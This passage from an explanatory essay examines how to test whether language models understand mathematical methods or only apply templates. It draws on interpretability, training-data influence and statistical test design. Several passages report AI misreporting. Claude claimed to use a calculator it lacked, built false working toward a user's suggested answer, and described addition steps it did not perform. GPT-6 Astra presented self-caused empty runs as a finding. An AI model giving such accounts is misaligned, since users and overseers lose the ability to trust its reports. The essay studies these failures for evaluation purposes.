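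All of these models are now old, and none of the concepts was a mathematical procedure. More recent results on theory of mind suggest that the gap depends on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that recognise a character's mental state can use it to predict or judge what the character does. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second, the gaps were between −0.8 and 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions than on recognition. A tester would therefore have to measure the gap for each mathematical procedure rather than assume there is one.

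The same comparison works for a model's description of its own habits. According to *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to describe themselves consistently, such a description is meaningful only if it predicts the model's behaviour. Its example is a model's description of which requests it refuses. For equations, a tester could ask a model when it would divide first and when it would expand the bracket, then give it 3(x + 1) = 15 and 3(x + 1) = 16 in new conversations and compare the methods it uses with its answer.

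### Tracing a computation

A model's behaviour may match the method it describes even if it calculates another way, because different methods can give the same answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The paper's method, simplified, has five steps.

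1. A language model passes numbers through a series of layers containing units called neurons. A single neuron usually helps with many unrelated jobs, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the neurons, with 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt through the replacement and record which features become active. They add error terms wherever the replacement differs from the original model.
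3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer.
4. They remove the weak links and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
5. They test the diagram by changing the activity of features in the original model.

For example, the model correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

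Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They published successful cases and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of what the model does.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In one of these cases, Claude had to calculate 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the answer at about 92. Another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

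The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Their trace of the original answer shows no such steps. They explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add separately, as training strengthened whatever produced correct predictions, so nothing in training required its description to match its computation.

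Claude's account is partly accurate, because Claude did use a memorised sum for the last digits. It also correctly describes a valid method. The account shows that Claude can explain carrying, which is what a question about the purpose of a step is meant to test, but it is unreliable evidence of how Claude adds.

Claude can apply the same piece of arithmetic in situations that don't look like addition problems, so the mismatch between its account and its computation doesn't show that it has only a narrow trick. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

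### When a model uses its written steps

Claude described its addition after giving the answer. Steps that a model writes before the answer are different, because the model can read the earlier ones while it writes the later ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes uses these steps to reach its answer and sometimes doesn't. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it did calculate the square root of 64 as an intermediate step.

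When Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. In another version, the last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had already got 4 as the final answer. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its working to lead to the new one.

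Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, studied written steps in a much smaller model, which they trained from scratch on 90,000 worked problems. The problems used GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. For 36 + 59, the solver adds 3 and 5 to get 8, then 6 and 9 to get 15. The solver carries the 1, which raises the 8 to 9, and writes the 5 after it to get 95.

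To find out whether the model used these steps, the researchers blocked it from reading an earlier step while it wrote a later one. The model's predictions were worse when they blocked a step that the later one depended on than when they blocked an irrelevant one. If the model had written the steps without using them, it wouldn't have mattered which one they blocked.

Early in training, when fewer than 10% of its answers were correct, the model had already learned how the steps fit together but still got many of the small sums wrong. Its accuracy then rose to about 60% as it got better at the small sums, and eventually passed 80%. Someone judging the model only by its early answers would have thought it knew almost nothing about the procedure.

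Later in training, the researchers could more easily read the results of small sums from the model's internal activity just before it wrote them. They compare this to mental arithmetic, where a person remembers the answer to 6 + 9 without counting. The model therefore combined a written procedure with memorised facts, much as people do.

A model trained on only one way of working is likely to depend on its written steps. A commercial model may depend on them less. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that information about a model's answer appears well before the model can reliably state it, so some of the later working may add little.

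Someone without access to a model's internals could change a number in its working and ask it to continue. If the change carries through to the answer, the model is using that step. If it doesn't, the model may not be using its working, or it may have corrected the changed number.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four open models do short calculations without written working in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part of the model with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

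Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Many of these patterns together make 158 the most probable answer to 226 − 68, though no single one determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between a general algorithm and the memorisation of individual sums.

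They could match 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. Accuracy on other problems fell less, so the neurons contribute to the answers as expected.

However, these models read a number like 226 as a single token, so they have no separate digits to carry between. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. For *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues trained a very small model of this kind only on arithmetic. Its attention mechanism looks up earlier digits, and the model used one part of it to add pairs of digits and another to bring in the carry. Column addition would describe this model's method more accurately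 than Claude's. Larger models may also track carries. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research that traces off-by-one errors in long additions to noise in an internal carry signal.

Other researchers found something more like an algorithm in general-purpose models too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by manipulating their positions on it.

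Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, went further by identifying neurons that do the adding in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of Nikankin's models. They found 28 in one layer. Some track whether the sum is odd or even, and others track its remainder after division by 5, 10 or larger numbers up to 100. Together, these remainders identify the sum. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

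A neuron that responds to even answers looks like a rule of thumb when a researcher studies it alone, but like part of a single procedure when they study it alongside neurons that track the other remainders. Whether a researcher describes the computation as "heuristics" or an "algorithm" therefore depends partly on which neurons they group together. But Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, while Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that a model may use both heuristics and exact computation, and that the paper's methods cannot single out one algorithm.

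Llama uses the same neurons to work out months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

This resembles a solver who handles a changed rule by translating the problem into a familiar one, such as converting base-eight numbers to base ten. It also makes some wrong answers easier to interpret. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting two full years (24 months) leaves 6. On months problems that Llama got wrong, the internal sum was still correct in 63% of the tests, so the conversion had failed rather than the addition. The wrong month alone would not show which step had failed.

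### Which documents teach a method

Researchers can also investigate whether a model has learned a method by finding which parts of its training data affect its answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

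The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the probability of the answer changes. That would cost far too much, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the change from how the probabilities of the document and the answer each depend on the model's parameters. For each question, they ranked a sample of 5 million training documents by this estimate.

For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in these documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem, using a formula or code.

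A document that gives the height of Mount Everest helps a model state that height but not the height of another mountain. A document that explains how to find a slope by dividing the change in y by the change in x helps with any slope question. For example, it helps with the line through (1, 3) and (4, 9), whose slope is 6/3 = 2, even if it never mentions those points. If a model has learned a method, the same documents should therefore influence its answers to many questions, whereas retrieved answers should each depend on their own documents.

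Ruis and colleagues found that, in three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others that required the same calculation. Factual questions did not show this pattern. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones.

These results are good evidence that the models did not just look up stored answers, at least on easy tasks that they could already do reliably. They don't show that the models had learned what the steps were for. A model could also learn a template from documents that demonstrate a method, and those documents would then influence its answers to every problem that fits the template. Correct answers to variants that use the same method have the same limitation.

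A follow-up experiment could give the model variants of ordinary problems in which a rule has been changed. If documents that explain why a step works influenced its answers to the variants more than its answers to the ordinary problems, this would suggest that the model uses those explanations to adapt the method.

### Mechanism or ability

One view of this evidence is that deep knowledge depends on the internal mechanism. Two solvers can give the same answers throughout a test and still fail on different problems afterwards, and their mechanisms may show which ones. For example, language models write the first digit of a sum before the others, so they have to anticipate any carry. The models studied in *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) seemed to look only one digit ahead.

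In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the units determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. A solver who works out the carry from the tens alone cannot tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. With two numbers and random digits, this uncertainty arises in 10% of cases. With four numbers, the carry from the units can be as large as 3, and the uncertainty arises in 30% of cases. The models did fairly well with two numbers and badly with several, as expected if they used this shortcut. A tester who had seen a model add only two numbers well might have expected it to manage four.

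But a good mechanism isn't enough for deep knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation. The solution is elegant and general, but the network cannot explain it, choose another method or recognise a problem that requires one.

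The other view is that depth consists of what a solver can do, such as explain steps, adapt them and choose between methods. This is closer to how education researchers use the term and to how teachers judge students, whose mechanisms they can't inspect. It also doesn't require solvers to report their mental processes accurately. People misreport their methods too. An adult may add 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1, but describe carrying when a child asks how it's done. This mismatch doesn't show that the adult fails to understand carrying.

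The second view is the better basis for a test, and evidence about mechanisms helps the tester predict which abilities will extend to new problems. On this view, a model's explanation should count as evidence of what the model knows about a method only if the model can apply what it explains. The explanation may also be useful to others. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) found that giving one model's written reasoning to other models often makes their answers more consistent.

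An inaccurate account is more serious when someone relies on it to check the model's work. If Claude guesses a cosine but says it used a calculator, a reader will probably trust the number.

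## What the scores can and cannot show

Suppose a model answers a method-breaking variant with the result that the familiar method would give, and a tester concludes that the model knows the method only as a template. The tester is relying on three premises:

- A solver that has only a template fails method-breaking variants in a predictable way, by running the familiar method anyway.
- A solver with deep procedural knowledge does not fail in this way.
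- Nothing else caused the failure.

If a model correctly answers a variant that a template alone would get wrong, it probably has more than a template, unless it has already seen the variant, has another template that fits it, or can find the answer by trial and error. Even when none of these exceptions applies, a correct answer establishes only part of deep procedural knowledge, which also includes explaining the steps and choosing among methods.

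The premises are also too strict. Competent people sometimes fall for an altered problem, so a solver with deep knowledge will make an occasional carry-over error. It is more realistic to ask how often each kind of solver gives each kind of answer. These are invented rates for one method-breaking variant:

| Answer | Solver with only a template | Solver with deep knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar method's answer | 80% | 5% |
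| Another wrong answer | 10% | 10% |
| The correct answer | 10% | 85% |

At these rates, a solver with only a template is 16 times as likely as the other solver to give the familiar method's answer, so that answer is strong evidence that the solver has only a template. Both solvers are equally likely to give any other wrong answer, so those answers don't help tell them apart.

To estimate the real rates, a tester would need to know beforehand what the solvers know. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on one standard method at a time comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, although it had already learned other mathematics.

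### Failures with another cause

Method-breaking variants may simply be harder than their seeds, as Huang and colleagues intended MATH-Perturb's hard variants to be. To account for this, a tester can compare them with unrelated problems that are just as hard but don't resemble a familiar problem, rather than with same-method variants.

Problems of equal difficulty are hard to find. In an analysis of 2025 results, the research group Epoch AI combined two published sets of ratings into one scale for competition problems. The first three problems of the AIME are at level 2, the last two at level 6, and the hardest olympiad problems at level 9. The best public models of the time scored above 95% at level 5 but only 69% at level 6. The 69% figure is rough because only four AIME problems were at level 6. Still, a tester who misjudged difficulty by one level could easily change a model's measured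 accuracy by 20 points.

It would be safer to match the method-breaking variants and the unrelated problems for difficulty by having people solve both sets than by using how often other language models solve them. These people should know the necessary mathematics but not have practised the seed problems. If the other models also carry the familiar method over, they will score low on the variants and make them look harder than they are. The tester will then choose unrelated problems that are too hard, and the effect of the template will disappear from the comparison.

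A wrong answer can also be a lapse, because language models usually generate text partly at random and may solve a problem on one attempt but miss it on the next. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's 69% score to unreliability because the model had solved each of the four problems at least once in four attempts. This result would be expected if the model had a 69% chance of success on each attempt, since it would then solve a given problem at least once in four attempts 99% of the time.

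Repeated attempts help separate lapses from templates, because a template should keep producing the same wrong answer. Many models will fall in between. On the seating problem, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried the old method over in three of 20 attempts. A single attempt would probably have missed this weakness or made it look like the model's normal behaviour. Reporting how often the error occurs is more informative than deciding whether the model "has" a template.

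### One correct answer, two kinds of knowledge

Star and Stylianides use a problem they call the Fractions Task to show that a correct answer can reveal little about the knowledge behind it. In the task, a fifth-grade student tries to find a fraction between two given positive fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. For 1/2 and 2/3, this gives 3/5, which lies between them. Prospective teachers check the method on other pairs, state a general rule, and say whether it would be mathematically appropriate to teach that rule.

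One prospective teacher stated the rule correctly. This person may have worked it out from the student's examples, which requires analysis, or remembered it, since it is a known property of fractions. Star and Stylianides describe both possibilities and add that a short written answer can't show which is right without an interview.

In their next answer, the same person wrote that it would be appropriate to teach the rule if someone could find an explanation of why it works. Star and Stylianides reasonably think this is evidence that the person wasn't recalling the rule, but people can remember a rule without having seen a proof of it.

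A second prospective teacher suggested adding the two fractions and dividing by two. This always gives a fraction between them, but it isn't the student's method. A scorer who checks only whether the rule works would mark it correct, even though the prospective teacher had misunderstood what the student did.

Star and Stylianides add that many mathematics educators think a question may reveal conceptual knowledge in one student and not in another, even if both answer correctly. The same is true of language models, so a tester can't label an item "a test of deep knowledge" for every model.

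A follow-up question can make recall a less likely explanation for a correct answer. The rule of adding the numerators and adding the denominators works because, when b and d are positive, a/b < c/d means that ad < bc, and the same cross-multiplication shows that (a + c)/(b + d) lies between the two fractions. The tester could write minus one half as 1/(−2) and ask for a number between it and 1/3. The memorised rule gives 2/1 = 2, which is larger than both. A solver who knows that the denominators must be positive will rewrite the first fraction as (−1)/2 and get 0/5 = 0, which is between them.

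### Correct answers without deep knowledge

Published variants can end up in training data. Once the altered seating problem is online, a model may memorise its answer, 1/36, or the formula for any number of people n, which is 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)). Changing the number of people can reveal a memorised answer but not a memorised formula.

A model that has memorised the formula has a second template. It uses one when the problem asks for three people to sit in consecutive seats, and the other when the three must present in a specific order. It will answer both problems correctly, which is enough for anyone who needs only those two kinds of answer. The difference between memorising the formula and generalising the method matters when a problem fits neither template.

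A tester can make a second template less useful by changing two rules at once. For example, a solver has to find x from −4 × x + 2 < 12, with the unusual rule that addition comes before multiplication. The problem then means −4(x + 2) < 12. Dividing by −4 reverses the inequality, so x + 2 > −3 and x > −5. Each combination of mistakes gives a different answer:

| | Adds first, as the new rule requires | Multiplies first, as usual |
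|---|---|---|
| Reverses the inequality | x > −5 | x > −2.5 |
| Forgets to reverse it | x < −5 | x < −2.5 |

The wrong answer therefore shows which adjustment the solver missed. If a method depends on ten rules, and a tester can change or keep each one independently, there are 1,024 combinations, and a solver relying on templates would need many of them to cover every case. A solver who knows which steps depend on which rule could work out each combination as it came up.

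A solver that responds correctly to each rule and can combine its responses has much of what VanLehn and Brown meant by knowing a procedure's constraints, even if it does this by combining small templates, one for each rule. Calling that knowledge a set of templates would no longer predict where the solver will fail. A practical difficulty is that problems with several changes are harder, so the tester needs new unrelated problems to compare them with.

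A model can also find an answer by searching, without understanding the method, which is why testers often forbid code. Even without code, a model that writes long working can try one candidate after another.

Larger numbers make a complete search impractical, but a solver can sometimes still find the answer from a pattern in smaller cases. With 10, 11 and 12 people, the answers to the seating problem are 1/36, 1/45 and 1/55. The denominators are consecutive triangular numbers, which are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. A solver who notices this can get the answer for 1,000 people, 1/498,501, without knowing why it is correct.

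Searching is sometimes a sign of good judgement, because a solver may turn to it after noticing that the usual method doesn't apply. The tester can check whether the model also searches on the seed problems. If it uses the usual method there and searches only when that method fails, it has probably recognised the difference between the problems. A model that searches every time may not have considered the usual method.

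### A combined protocol

No single kind of item deals with all these objections, but a tester can combine several kinds that use the same seed problems.

1. Choose seeds that have a well-known method and that the model solves in nearly every attempt. A model can't carry over a method it doesn't have.
2. For each seed, write one same-method variant, one changed-rule variant and one method-breaking variant. Record the correct answers and any answer that the familiar method gives when the solver doesn't adjust it.
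3. Check that the variants still look like their seeds. Huang and colleagues used a program that ranked all 279 original problems by their similarity to each variant. The right original nearly always came first, even for the hard variants.
4. For each method-breaking variant, find an unrelated problem that people find equally hard.
5. Give the model each problem several times, in a new conversation each time and without code. Count refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong answers.
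6. Ask for other ways to solve each seed, and ask which method is best for a stated goal.
7. Ask what the steps are for, including a question about the condition that the method-breaking variant violates. Use new conversations, so that the question doesn't give the model a hint about the variant.
8. Keep the problems private, and replace them if they leak.

The tester should report these results separately instead of adding them into one score. Strategy coverage, for example, may be high in a model that often uses a method where it doesn't apply, and an average would hide this. It is also useful to compare the answers about a condition with the results on the variant that violates it:

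| | Solves the variant | Carries the familiar method over |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the condition correctly | Best evidence of deep knowledge | Can state the condition but did not apply it |
| Does not explain the condition | May have used search, a second template or another method | Best evidence of a template |

Two models could have the same accuracy on the variants for different reasons. One can state a condition but doesn't apply it, and may improve if the prompt reminds it to check. The other can't state the condition and probably needs to learn it first.

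### Measuring the template effect

The template effect is the accuracy that a model loses because a problem resembles one with a familiar method, after allowing for the problem's difficulty. The tester estimates it by subtraction:

template effect = accuracy on matched unrelated problems − accuracy on method-breaking variants

The following numbers are invented. A model attempts 200 problems of each kind, once each, with these results:

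| Kind of problem | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same-method variants | 190 | 95% |
| Method-breaking variants | 160 | 80% |
| Matched unrelated problems | 168 | 84% |

The model scores 80 on method-breaking variants, 15 points lower than on same-method variants. It scores 84 on unrelated problems of the same difficulty as the method-breaking variants, where no familiar method can mislead it. Difficulty therefore seems to explain 11 of the 15 points, and the template effect is the remaining 4.

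Even the 4 points may be due to chance. For two separate sets of problems, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −3.5 to 11.5 points. These results don't show that the model relies on a template, but they don't show that it doesn't, either.

The tester would need about 1,440 problems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 4 points at the usual 5% significance threshold. MATH-Perturb contains roughly a fifth that many method-breaking variants. About 120 problems of each kind would be enough to detect a 15-point effect, such as a score of 84% on the matched problems and 69% on the method-breaking variants.

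Giving the model the same problems repeatedly only partly makes up for having too few. Further attempts add nothing if the model always solves some problems and always misses the others, but they are as useful as new problems if it has the same chance of solving each one. If half of the variation comes from differences between problems and half from the model's inconsistency, making ten attempts at each problem would reduce the number of problems needed of each kind from 1,440 to about 800.

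Adding more problems doesn't correct a difference in difficulty between the two sets. If the unrelated problems are 4 points easier than the method-breaking variants, a model with no template will still appear to have a template effect of 4 points, and a larger test will make this false result look more certain. The tester should therefore also report people's scores on the two sets, with their own margin of error.

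Carry-over errors provide evidence that doesn't depend on the matching. In the invented example, the model gave 40 wrong answers to the method-breaking variants. Suppose the familiar method gives an answer to every variant, and 24 of the wrong answers are the same as the familiar method's. The model then made carry-over errors on 12% of the variants, with a 95% range of about 8% to 17%. Coincidence could explain a few of these errors, but it is unlikely to explain all 24 if the problems have many possible answers.

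Carry-over errors made up 12% of the answers, but the estimated template effect is only 4 points, probably because the model would have missed some of those problems anyway. A solver who can't find a new method may fall back on the old one. The template effect estimates how much the resemblance lowers accuracy, while the carry-over rate shows how often the model gives the familiar method's answer where it is wrong. The carry-over rate may matter more to a user, because an answer from a standard method looks trustworthy.

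On a variant where the familiar method gets stuck, a model may keep trying that method and then stop without solving the problem. The failure lowers its accuracy and so adds to the template effect, but it doesn't produce a recognisable carry-over error.

### Models that prove open theorems

AI systems can now do research mathematics, so a test based on altered school and competition problems may seem out of date. In November 2026, for example, mathematicians confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *28 November 2026* (2026), an issue of the daily news digest seldon.report, Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein's team at Waterloo each rebuilt the 76,000-line proof on isolated computers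 and confirmed it.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the proof can't be a memorised solution with new numbers. It is also good evidence that every method in it applies where the proof uses it, because Lean accepts the use of a theorem only with a proof that its conditions hold. For instance, Lean rejects an attempt to cancel x from both sides of x(x + 2) = 3x without a proof that x is not zero. A finished proof therefore can't contain this kind of carry-over error.

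The proof is much weaker evidence that a model checks such conditions itself. A model working with Lean can try a theorem that doesn't apply, read the error message and try something else. The finished proof doesn't show how often this happened, or how much the people involved guided the choice of methods. A famous success also doesn't show how often the same system fails on other problems.

Most work doesn't come with a checker like Lean. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A solver who never looks beyond a first attempt is unlikely to notice that the method was unsuitable, so this is a reason to suspect that the models don't reliably check for this.

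Reusing an idea is a mistake only if the idea doesn't fit. Mathematicians reuse ideas constantly, and a first attempt may be good enough. To show that the models were carrying methods over to tasks where they don't work, Epoch would have needed pairs of tasks that looked alike, with a standard approach that worked on one and failed on the other. The tasks also required other skills, such as picking out the important findings, so we can't tell from a failure alone what caused it.

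*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a more specific example from Epoch's previous round of tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Counting correct answers is a standard way to measure ability, but it works only if the models have enough tokens to finish. GPT-6 Astra apparently didn't check that they did.

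This is one experiment by one model, in a round of only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Still, the experiment shows that a very capable model can make this kind of mistake. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Inventing a new method and recognising that an old one doesn't apply are separate abilities. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that recent models, asked to invent a technique for training AI, achieved at most 15% of the improvement produced by a human-designed technique they had never seen. The models may have known that their existing methods were inadequate and still failed to think of a better one, so the low result is little evidence of whether they check a method's conditions.

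Altered problems can test this checking more directly, because the tester knows which condition has changed and can keep everything else easy. They may work better with stronger models. If a model that solves research problems gets an altered school problem wrong, the mathematics was probably not too hard. Its accuracy on matched problems will also be close to 100%, which makes small differences easier to detect. If it scores 99% on matched problems and 95% on method-breaking variants, the tester needs about 280 of each to detect the 4-point difference, instead of 1,440.

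A tester could also measure how much a model depends on an outside checker by giving it the same variants with and without Lean. If the model makes carry-over errors when it works alone but corrects them when Lean rejects a step, it can repair a bad choice of method once the problem has been detected for it. A user who asks for an ordinary written solution would not have Lean to catch those errors.
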